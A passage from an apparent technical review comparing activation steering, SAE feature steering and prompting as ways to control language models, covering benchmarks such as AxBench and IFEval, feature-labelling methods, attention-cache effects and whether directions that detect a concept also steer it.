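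The view has stronger support on IFEval, a benchmark in which a script checks whether a response obeys a formal instruction, such as avoiding commas or writing in Korean. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of format instruction and 14 languages. Gemma 2 9B satisfied 11.4% of the instructions without being given them, and 13.4% with a fixed vector at one layer. Letting the vector's strength depend on the token raised this to 66.1%. The method of *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024), which adjusts the strength at each token by a simpler rule, reached 30.8%. So a fixed vector at one layer barely helps when an instruction requires different things at different points.

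But the best replacement model reached 71.9% on Gemma 2 9B, well below the 85.7% for prompting. Prompting also did better on Phi-3 Mini, by 72.5% to 69.0%. On the other two models, an intervention did better than prompting. The best method on Mistral 7B was a set of fixed vectors at all layers, which reached 69.2% compared with 61.8% for prompting, a result this view would not have predicted.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that training the intervention to imitate the prompted activations usually worked worse here than training it to make the desired response more probable. For several types of instruction, the match with the prompted activations barely improved during training. They conclude that the prompt's effect in these cases does not lie along a single direction. This is their best evidence that a prompt does something a single vector cannot, even when the vector's strength can vary.

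Some of the remaining gap arises because the researchers trained only one intervention for each instruction type, even though five of the types contain a detail that changes, such as whether to write two sections or three. Without those five types, the all-layer replacement beat prompting on three of the four models. On Gemma 2 9B it still trailed prompting, 78.1% to 85.4%.

*DIAL* (2026) removes the restriction to one direction. Its small network takes in the text of an instruction and computes, for each token, both a direction and how far to push. It learns from the model's own next-token probabilities with the instruction ($\pi_{\text{prompted}}$) and without it ($\pi_{\text{base}}$):

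$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{prompted}}^{\,\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the target is the prompted model, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is an exaggerated version of that model. On AxBench with Gemma 2 9B, the method scored 0.757 at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.059 at $\alpha = 2$, compared with 1.049 for prompting. On IFEval it reached at most 53.8%, while prompting reached 72.8% and led on all six models tested. One network had to handle every instruction, including unseen wordings, which is harder than learning a single instruction. Even so, applying a direction at one layer did not match prompting on format, although the direction changed from token to token.

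The same pattern appears when researchers vary how specific a request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked about equally well at three levels of detail. Interventions could match or beat it at the most general level but fell further behind as the requests became more specific.

### One edited token in place of a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether changing a token that is already there can have the same effect as adding a prompt token. They begin with a single attention head. Each earlier token $j$ has a value $v_j$, the information it can pass on, and a weight $a_j$, which sets how much of it the current token takes in. The head's output is the weighted average

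$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the query $q$ comes from the current token, the key $k_j$ comes from the earlier one, and $d$ is the length of these vectors.

A one-token prompt $p$ adds $a_p v_p$ to the top of the fraction and $a_p$ to the bottom. To get the same output without it, we can edit the last token of the question, $t$, so that it does the work of both:

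$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

Suppose values are single numbers, $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, and $p$ has weight 3 and value 6. The edited token then needs weight 4 and value 5. Either way, the total is 20 in the numerator and 4 in the denominator.

A token's key and value both come from the same activation, so a single edit has to set both correctly. Zhu and Zhu prove that such an edit exists if some direction changes the token's attention weight without changing its value. One can then set the value first and move along that direction to correct the weight.

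The proof assumes that all other activations stay fixed, and it covers only one head at one layer. The edit is also specific to one later token. The same edit works for another later token if the difference between the two tokens' queries is perpendicular to two particular directions. Otherwise, the error is at most proportional to the distance from the queries that meet this condition. Longer prompts add more conditions, and an exact match may not exist for several heads at once. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the error grew with that distance and generally grew with prompt length.

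An edit to the activations can therefore reproduce at least part of what a prompt does through attention. But this edit depends on the prompt, the question and the later token, while a steering vector has to work for any text. Zhu and Zhu built such edits for safety prompts, accounting for all attention heads, and found that they only partly resembled the difference-in-means vector for safety.

They then tried a much simpler method, which they call Prefix Steering. It adds an ordinary difference-in-means vector only to the last token of the prompt, or to that token and the next four. They tested it on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They tried to make the models refuse harmful requests, be positive, be polite, and write the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text.

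Steering only one to five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token, and it generally reduced accuracy less on exam and maths questions. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

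A short push has to be stronger to have the same effect on attention. If steering a set of tokens $S$ uses strength $\lambda$, the strength that approximately matches it at a single token $j$ is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If four tokens are weighted equally and full steering uses a strength of 0.1, steering a single token requires a strength of 0.4 to match it. Of the strengths Zhu and Zhu tried on OLMo 3 7B, the one this formula predicts came closest to the attention output of full steering. That strength may not be the best for behaviour, because matching full steering closely may also reproduce its damage.

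These results suggest that standard steering does harm partly because it adds the vector at every token, not only because the vector is fixed. When researchers add a fixed vector only once, attention carries its effect to later tokens in amounts that depend on the computation at each token, much as it does with an instruction.

The behaviour may instead have continued because of the text the model had already generated, with no lasting effect from the edited activation. After one edit, for example, the model began its answer with "Sorry", and a refusal followed naturally from that word. This explanation is less plausible for the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning, but Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between the two.

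### Edited tokens in the attention cache

While generating text, a model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Editing an activation changes the keys and values that later layers compute from it, and the changed versions stay in the cache. Under constant steering, each new token is therefore steered directly and also attends to earlier tokens that were steered. In the first reply, much of the context is the user's unedited question, but after 20 replies, most of it may be steered text. A steering strength that is harmless in one reply could thus become too strong in a long conversation.

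The 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues fits this account. They tuned every method on the first reply only. With their own method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that expressed it and were not fluent rose from 2% to 18%, much as if someone had gradually increased the steering strength. Most older methods did far worse. A method that takes its direction from the main axis of variation ended with 2% of replies both fluent and on the concept. The best older method, which rescales activations at several layers instead of adding a vector, fell from 52% to 37%.

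The model's own earlier replies could also cause the decline, because one repetitive reply makes the next more likely to be repetitive, with or without edited activations. To separate this effect from that of the cache, researchers could keep the steered text but recompute the cache without steering before each new reply. If the cache caused the decline, the decline should mostly disappear.

If the cache causes the problem, intervening on what attention brings in should work better than adding a vector to the residual stream at every token. Zhu and Zhu cite *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as an example of this approach, in which the intervention follows the contributions a prompt makes through attention. Prefix Steering should also degrade less over many turns, because it leaves only a few edited tokens in the cache, but Zhu and Zhu tested it only on single replies.

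An attention head's output is a weighted average over the text so far, so an instruction at the start of a conversation can get less weight as the conversation grows. This may be why the prompt in the 20-turn test also lost some of its effect.

### The role of instruction training

Prompting's advantage may come mostly from training models to follow instructions, and little from attention. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, use attention in the same way but have had little or no such instruction training.

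But instruction training also helps steering. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Xu tried to make the models explain things by analogy, steering them along the difference-in-means direction between requests for an analogy and requests for a technical explanation. The direction existed in every base model, but steering along it had almost no effect on the base versions of Gemma 2. It partly worked on the base versions of Qwen 2.5, whose developers had included instruction data in the original training. The two families also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data.

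*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) suggests why instruction tuning might make steering easier. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B named the right software tool for 10% of requests, but the right tool could be read from its last-layer activations for 82%. In instruction-tuned models, the steering directions lined up 1.5 to 1.9 times as strongly with the output direction for the tool's name as in base models. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the link between what the model represents and what it writes, which should help any method that changes the representation. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* found that vectors from instruction-tuned models could steer base models better than the base models' own vectors.

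The replacement models support the same conclusion. Their vectors are derived from a prompt's effect on an instruction-tuned model, and they perform about as well as the prompt on topics and personas. An intervention can therefore gain much of the benefit that prompting gets from instruction training.

Training helps both methods, but it may help prompting more. To test this, researchers would have to measure the gap between prompting and steering in matched base and instruction-tuned models. The gap should shrink or disappear in the base models if it comes from training, but remain if it comes from the way a prompt acts through attention. Xu found that prompting beat steering in all seven instruction-tuned models. On Gemma 2 9B, the overall score out of 5 was 3.22 for an ordinary request, 3.94 with steering and 4.54 with a request for an analogy.

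The base models would need a suitable prompt, such as several worked examples, because they often continue a command instead of following it. Steering must also have some effect on the base model in the chosen task. Otherwise prompting could outperform steering simply because the vector does nothing, as with analogies in Gemma 2.

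## The view that the comparisons understate interventions

A fourth explanation is that part of the measured gap between prompting and steering comes from how researchers ran the comparisons. They may have steered with mislabelled features, chosen poor steering strengths, or compared steering with a method that the model's training favours. The case is strongest for SAEs, which performed far worse than prompting in AxBench and also worse than difference-in-means.

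### What a label leaves out

AxBench took its concepts from the SAE feature labels on Neuronpedia, a public website. These labels are written in the usual way, from the texts that activate each feature, so they describe what the feature responds to. That may differ from what the model writes when someone turns the feature up.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Turning it up makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both observations. But someone who relied on the label "business competition" to steer the model would get text about war, and a judge looking for business competition would give that text a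 low score.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the usual labels with two kinds based on output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, much as the logit lens does with an activation, and describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

They then tested the labels by steering. The model generated one set of texts with the feature turned up and two sets with other, randomly chosen features turned up, and a judge picked the set that best matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with the usual labels, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. Combining all three descriptions raised this to about 66%. The usual labels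 are therefore poor guides to steering. Some of the failures that remained with the combined descriptions may come from features that have no clear effect, which no label can fix.

In AxBench, a wrong label hurts the SAE more than the other methods. Prompting puts the label into an instruction, and difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 learn from responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so all three target the labelled concept. The SAE feature exists before anyone labels it, so if the label is wrong, the judge checks for a concept that the feature never represented.

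The methods trained on examples also had a disadvantage, because some of the example text was awkward. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to relate its responses to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and ReFT-r1 is trained to make these responses more probable. Heyman and Vandeputte instead trained a fixed vector on a prompted model's activations. It scored 0.903 at a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, where ReFT-r1 had scored 0.630. The two methods differ in more than their training text, but the result shows that AxBench's best single direction performed much worse than the best possible one.

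Mislabelling can't explain why difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 also lost to prompting, since neither uses SAE labels to find its direction. Mislabelling is more relevant to how SAEs rank among the interventions than to the gap between interventions and prompting.

### Input features and output features

A feature's label can also be correct and still mislead about what turning the feature up will do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a feature in an early layer that is active on the word "primary". When they turned it up strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary", and produced "primary" itself only twice. The feature seems mainly to record which word the model has just read, so turning it up promotes what usually follows "primary" more than the word itself.

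They call this an input feature, and contrast it with output features, whose main role is to make particular tokens more likely. To tell them apart, they first apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder direction and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens, a list they call $\ell$. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

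$T$ contains the most strongly activating token from each of up to 100 sentences. If 18 of 20 such tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.9.

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up by ten times the value of the most active feature. They find the token from $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

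$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose it is 100,000, and turning up a coffee feature moves "coffee" from rank 5,000 to rank 1 and raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.6. The output score is then almost exactly 0.6. The "primary" feature had an output score of 0.000005, although its input score was 0.82. A late-layer feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up to a good strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

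Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. In the middle layers both scores were low, and few features in any layer scored high on both. The few that did often made the model produce words that go with the feature's top token instead of the token itself. A feature for "contact", for example, made the model write about "lenses".

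This supports the first explanation as much as the fourth. If most clearly labelled features only respond to the model's input, then the predict/control discrepancy also exists within the SAE's dictionary. Under the fourth explanation, the dictionary also contains good steering directions, but researchers chose the wrong ones.

### How much better selection helps

Choosing features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared. Without a filter, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, while random subsets of the same size brought no improvement. But this test is nearly circular, because the output score already measures whether the feature promotes the tokens counted in the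 test.

AxBench provides a more independent test, because its judge looks for the concept that the label names. The table shows the overall steering scores at two layers of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE scores in the second, third and fourth rows come from the new experiment, and the rest come from AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
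| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

LoRA is a form of finetuning that trains a small set of additional weights. With the strictest filter, SAE steering came close to ReFT-r1 at one layer and outperformed it at the other.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it came before any filtering. At layer 31, the unfiltered run already achieved three-quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. They suggest that the unfiltered gain may come from their different sample of instructions or from the instability of language-model judges. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

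Arad and colleagues' way of averaging probably contributed too. They averaged each rating over a concept's responses and then took the harmonic mean of the three averages, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averages over responses. Suppose one steered response is all about coffee and ignores the question, with ratings of 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, while another answers the question and never mentions coffee, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both responses zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and an overall score of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it raises the score most when a method steers some responses too little and others too much.

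The effect of the filter is easier to trust, because the filtered and unfiltered runs used the same judge and averaging. The strictest filter closed about a third of the remaining gap to prompting at layer 20 and about an eighth at layer 31. But raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.01 at layer 20 lowered the score from 0.373 to 0.338.

Filtering also changes which concepts are scored. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the published labels and scored the SAE on all of them, whereas the filtered scores exclude every concept whose feature fails the threshold. Across all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removes about 60% of features. A high average over the remaining concepts doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward an excluded one, and nobody measured how well prompting does on those that remain. AxBench's sampling already favoured SAEs in one respect, because the SAE supposedly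 had a feature for every concept tested.

Other ways of selecting features lead to similar conclusions. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They scored each SAE's interpretability by having a language model describe its features and then predict which new texts would activate them. They also scored how well each SAE steered the model on 100 concepts, following AxBench.

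SAEs with more interpretable features steered only slightly better. Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared for those with more than 500.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning them up changes the model's confidence in its next token. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens, the measure is

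$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j$$

and they kept the features that changed $C_k$ most in either direction. On Gemma 2 2B, the steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by output score and 0.328 with this measure. On Gemma 2 9B, the three scores were 0.142, 0.255 and 0.289. It may seem odd that the best criterion ignores which tokens become more likely. A feature that hardly changes the model's predictions cannot steer it toward anything, however, and removing such features seems to account for much of the benefit. The researchers also tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than a user could expect.

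They conclude that interpretability stops mattering among the best steering features, because an SAE's interpretability barely correlated (−0.07) with the percentage by which selection improved its score. But an SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, so this doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features whose activity correlated most with a behaviour did not give the best set for steering. SAEs often split one concept over several similar features, and features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe steered about equally well, so adding them to the set may help.

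### Labels from Stack Exchange

The most direct challenge to AxBench came in May 2026 from Jørgensen and Hansen, who replaced the machine-written labels with tags that people had chosen on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Someone who asks about a baseball rule, for example, might tag the post "baseball" and "mlb". The researchers took posts and comments from 11 sites on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports.

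They treat each SAE feature as a simple classifier. For every post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active, and predict that the post has a given tag if the share is above a threshold. They try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and keep the one with the best match score:

$$F1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, $FP$ is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts it misses. $\pi$ is the share of all posts that have the tag. The constant $\pi_0$ makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001, so false positives lower the score heavily.

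For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". A feature that picks out 40 of them and 2 others scores 80 / (80 + 20 + 60) = 0.50. With 20 false alarms instead of 2, it would score only 0.23. The formula thus gives a higher score to a feature that is active on baseball and almost nothing else, even if it misses many baseball posts.

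The researchers then drop tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best remaining pairs of feature and tag. They steer Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the feature in each pair, as Templeton and colleagues had done with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. For each pair, they try 20 clamping values on 20 instructions, repeatedly choosing the value that works best on some of the instructions and scoring it on the others.

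SAE steering scored much higher than it had in AxBench. At several of the sites, its overall score was about level with LoRA's in AxBench, though still below prompting's. On the concept score alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Layer 17 was not used to tune the procedure, so the improvement does not come only from fitting the procedure to one layer.

That last result separates two problems that AxBench's overall score combines. With good labels, the features put the concept into the text nearly as well as a prompt did, which suggests that mislabelling explains much of why the concept was missing. The remaining gap was mostly in relevance and fluency, which better labels don't fix. For example, when the researchers turned up a feature for China and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and other sights in Beijing. The answer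 scored 2 for concept and 0 for relevance.

Some steered answers were more successful. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge may also have been too strict at times. A feature for ornithology led the model to describe Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the answer 0 for concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear bias for or against particular methods.

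### Testing the rebuttal

Wu and colleagues report that they chose the strength in AxBench separately for each concept, and both Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did the same when they reproduced the benchmark's procedure. Jørgensen and Hansen appear to have misread this, since they write that AxBench used one strength for all features and list their own choice of a strength for each feature as a difference. Wu and colleagues used a single strength only when they tuned the methods' training settings, so AxBench did not handicap SAEs by forcing one strength on every feature. Jørgensen and Hansen did search more carefully, with 20 instructions per feature instead of 10, so their choices should be less noisy.

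The comparison that puts SAE features on par with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA's test was harder. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on expressing the original labels, such as "Biographical information about a person". They tested their own SAE features on expressing simple tags such as "baseball". When they reran prompting with the new tags, its score rose too, and they think the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA would probably have improved for the same reason.

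Selection affects this result, as it did with the output score. AxBench sampled 500 concepts per layer, while the new procedure searches for the 50 pairs in which a feature matches a popular tag especially well. In one of the study's own checks, the features selected by this procedure steered better than randomly chosen ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels. The new labels alone can't explain that difference, so part of the advantage must come from selecting features that are easier to steer with, or whose original labels were already better than average.

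In another check, removing the output-score filter made little difference. This is more favourable to interpretability, because matching features to tags was enough to find ones that steer well, without testing their effect on the model. It seems to conflict with the finding that the best detectors rarely control the output, possibly because the procedure favours features that stay active over much of a long post. A feature that tracks the topic of a whole discussion may influence what comes next more than one that responds to a single word. The two studies also used different threshold ranges, and Arad and colleagues saw their biggest gains at thresholds at least 100 times higher.

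The findings may not generalise far. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B with a different set of SAEs and failed to steer it well. They also found that very sparse SAEs were not much better for steering than less sparse ones, which fits poorly with the link to sparsity Wang and colleagues reported.

### An Eiffel Tower version of Golden Gate Claude

A public attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with the Eiffel Tower also used Llama 3.1 8B. It avoided the problem of sampled labels because the feature, from a middle layer, was active on texts that unambiguously mentioned the tower. It also involved far more work on a single concept than is possible in a benchmark.

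The usable range of strengths was narrow. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's highest observed value. Anthropic had used ten times the highest observed value for its bridge feature. At strengths well above the best one, the model wrote strings of "E E E E". The right strength also depended on the question. When asked "Who are you?", the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. So even a strength chosen separately for each concept, as in AxBench, suits some prompts better than others.

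The replication compared steering at the best single strength with a system prompt that required every response to refer to the tower. On 400 instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model.

Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction made the model mention the tower in more responses without making the text less fluent, whereas Wu and colleagues had found the opposite on Gemma. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more consistently, and penalising repeated tokens made the text more fluent. Wu and colleagues had considered such a penalty but left it out because people don't normally use models with one. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only marginally better than steering one, perhaps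 because the features were redundant.

Prompting still outperformed steering, even though the feature was correctly labelled and hand-picked and its strength was carefully tuned, so the usual complaints about benchmarks don't apply. With clamping and the changes to text generation, the concept score stayed far below the maximum of 2. Steering several features lowered the score slightly but improved fluency and relevance. One concept on one small model can't settle the matter, but better labelling seems unlikely to have closed this gap.

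### Whether prompting is a fair opponent

The other complaint is that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They don't train them to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20, and SAEs aren't trained for steering either. On this argument, if steering with a feature works less well than a prompt, that is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't represent baseball.

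People who want to control a model can reply that they don't care why a method works. The model they use already has the instruction training, and a prompt takes almost no effort to write, though steering works better on some tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen, who raise the complaint, largely accept this reply. They call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage", say this makes it less useful in a product, and see its main value in research.

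AxBench also gives steering an advantage that the complaint leaves out. It uses the judge's own ratings to pick the best of the 14 steering strengths, while the prompt gets a single attempt with no feedback from the judge. Picking the best of 14 differently worded prompts in the same way would presumably raise the prompting score too.

The original SAE results are still poor when prompting is left out of the comparison. In AxBench, SAE features scored lower than difference-in-means, which also adds a vector to the same model and gets no more help from instruction training. The advantage that prompting gets from instruction training therefore can't explain why SAEs did worse than other vectors, but poor labels and poor feature selection can.

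To test whether a feature's label is true, it is better to compare the effect of turning up that feature with the effect of turning up a random one in the same model, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do, than with the effect of a prompt. A feature can pass this test and still produce text that no user would accept. For example, turning up the ornithology feature makes the model describe Walt Disney as a bird, which few random features would do.

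## Does a direction that detects better also steer better?

Three of the four explanations lead to different answers. If probes steer badly because they find the wrong directions, a better detector may not steer better and could steer worse. If they steer badly because the push moves activations out of their normal range, the size of the push should matter more than which of two good detectors supplies the direction. If researchers have mostly used wrong labels and poorly chosen steering strengths, a good detector should steer well once they correct those mistakes. The view about prompts is compatible with either answer, since it concerns the limits of any fixed vector.

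AxBench showed that directions that detect equally well can differ greatly in how well they steer, and that picking the SAE features that detect best does not improve steering. These results don't settle whether steering tends to improve as detection does, and studies of that question disagree.

### Questions about invented places

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares two behaviours. A single vector both detects and steers one of them, but the best detectors of the other steer it badly. Most of the tests use the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B.

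The first behaviour is a matter of format. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped its answer in a code fence, a line of three backticks above and below. The researchers took the row of the unembedding matrix for an opening brace and subtracted the row for the fence:

$$d_{\text{format}} \propto W[\text{brace}] - W[\text{fence}]$$

The inner product with this vector distinguished fenced answers from clean ones. Adding the vector at layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the fence from every answer and left the content correct, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

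This success is less surprising because detecting and steering with the vector are almost the same operation near the output. An activation's inner product with the vector is roughly the difference between the logit lens's scores for the two tokens, and adding the vector raises one score relative to the other. A difference-in-means vector computed from fenced and clean activations was nearly orthogonal to this vector.

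The second behaviour is making things up. Galeone and colleagues asked 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. The model fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onward, a linear probe and difference-in-means each separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with the difference-in-means vector made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused.

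To find a direction that would produce refusals, the researchers again used the unembedding matrix. They took the average of the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", and subtracted the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They also built a second detector by hand, from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus confident ones such as "Paris". The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.12 for this detector and −0.06 for difference-in-means. Both values are small, so neither detector is close to the refusal direction. For comparison, two unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value.

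Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and treat this consistency as a sign of something general about language models. But the hand-picked lists share words. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. The detector uses five words on each side and the refusal direction four. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the shared words alone would give

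$$\cos = \frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11$$

The researchers used the same lists for every model, so the agreement between models may come largely from the lists.

It is also unclear how well the refusal direction controls the model. In a first test on 20 easy questions about invented things, the model refused 60% without any intervention, 85% with the hand-picked detector, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to that detector. A mixture of the two did best, at 90%:

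$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{detect}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\text{refuse}\perp}$$

Here $\theta$ is 15°, which gives weights of 0.97 and 0.26. With only 20 questions, these steered results differ by one or two answers.

The rotated direction then raised refusals from 13% to 60% on 30 harder questions, which asked about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It caused one false refusal on 55 questions about real things. However, Galeone and colleagues did not try the unrotated detector on the harder questions, where it may have done just as well.

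They also found that the angle between the detector and the control direction does not predict how steerable a behaviour is. When they built the detector from activations for both behaviours, the cosine was near chance for both, although format was easy to steer and fabrication was not. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20, similar to the Gemma models, but it refused every question about an invented thing without any steering. The two detectors that separated invented from real things almost perfectly had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure an angle.

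The result for difference-in-means still stands, since it doesn't depend on any list of words. It shows that a direction can detect perfectly and steer the wrong way. Galeone and colleagues think the direction captured differences in how the questions were put together. If so, it relied on a spurious correlation. However, another of their detectors also separated obscure real things from well-known ones, which suggests that the model does represent how well it knows a subject.

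### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) explain mathematically how a direction can detect a concept well and still have little effect. They represent a concept by a set of tokens, such as "coffee" and "espresso", and measure its expression by the tokens' total probability. Let $r_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_t$ be the token's probability.

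A small push $v$ changes the score of token $t$ by about $(Jv)_t$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of all the scores with respect to the activation. Converting scores to probabilities gives

$$\Delta p_t \approx p_t\Big((Jv)_t - \sum_s p_s (Jv)_s\Big)$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its score rises by more than the weighted average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance, which splits into three factors:

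$$\sum_t r_t\,\Delta p_t \;\approx\; \text{Cov}_p(r, Jv) \;=\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation all weight each token by its probability.

Suppose the next word is "coffee" with probability 0.1, "tea" with probability 0.4 and "water" with probability 0.5. If a push raises only coffee's score by 1, the average rises by 0.1, so coffee's probability rises by about 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. If a push instead raises coffee's score by 0.5 and tea's by 2, the average rises by 0.85, and coffee's probability changes by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.85) = −0.035. In this second case the alignment is negative, and coffee becomes less likely even though its score went up.

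Capacity measures how much the push changes the output at all. It is zero if the later layers ignore $v$.

Responsiveness depends only on the context. For a single token with probability $p$, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.3 when $p$ is 0.1 and about 0.03 when $p$ is 0.001. Raising only that token's score by a small amount $\delta$ changes its probability by $p(1-p)\,\delta$, or 0.09δ in the first case and 0.001δ in the second. The same push therefore moves the likelier token about 90 times as much. For example, it is much easier to bring coffee into a sentence about breakfast than into one about tax law. Responsiveness accounts for a factor of about 9.5, and capacity accounts for the other 9.5 because changing the score of a very unlikely token barely changes the output.

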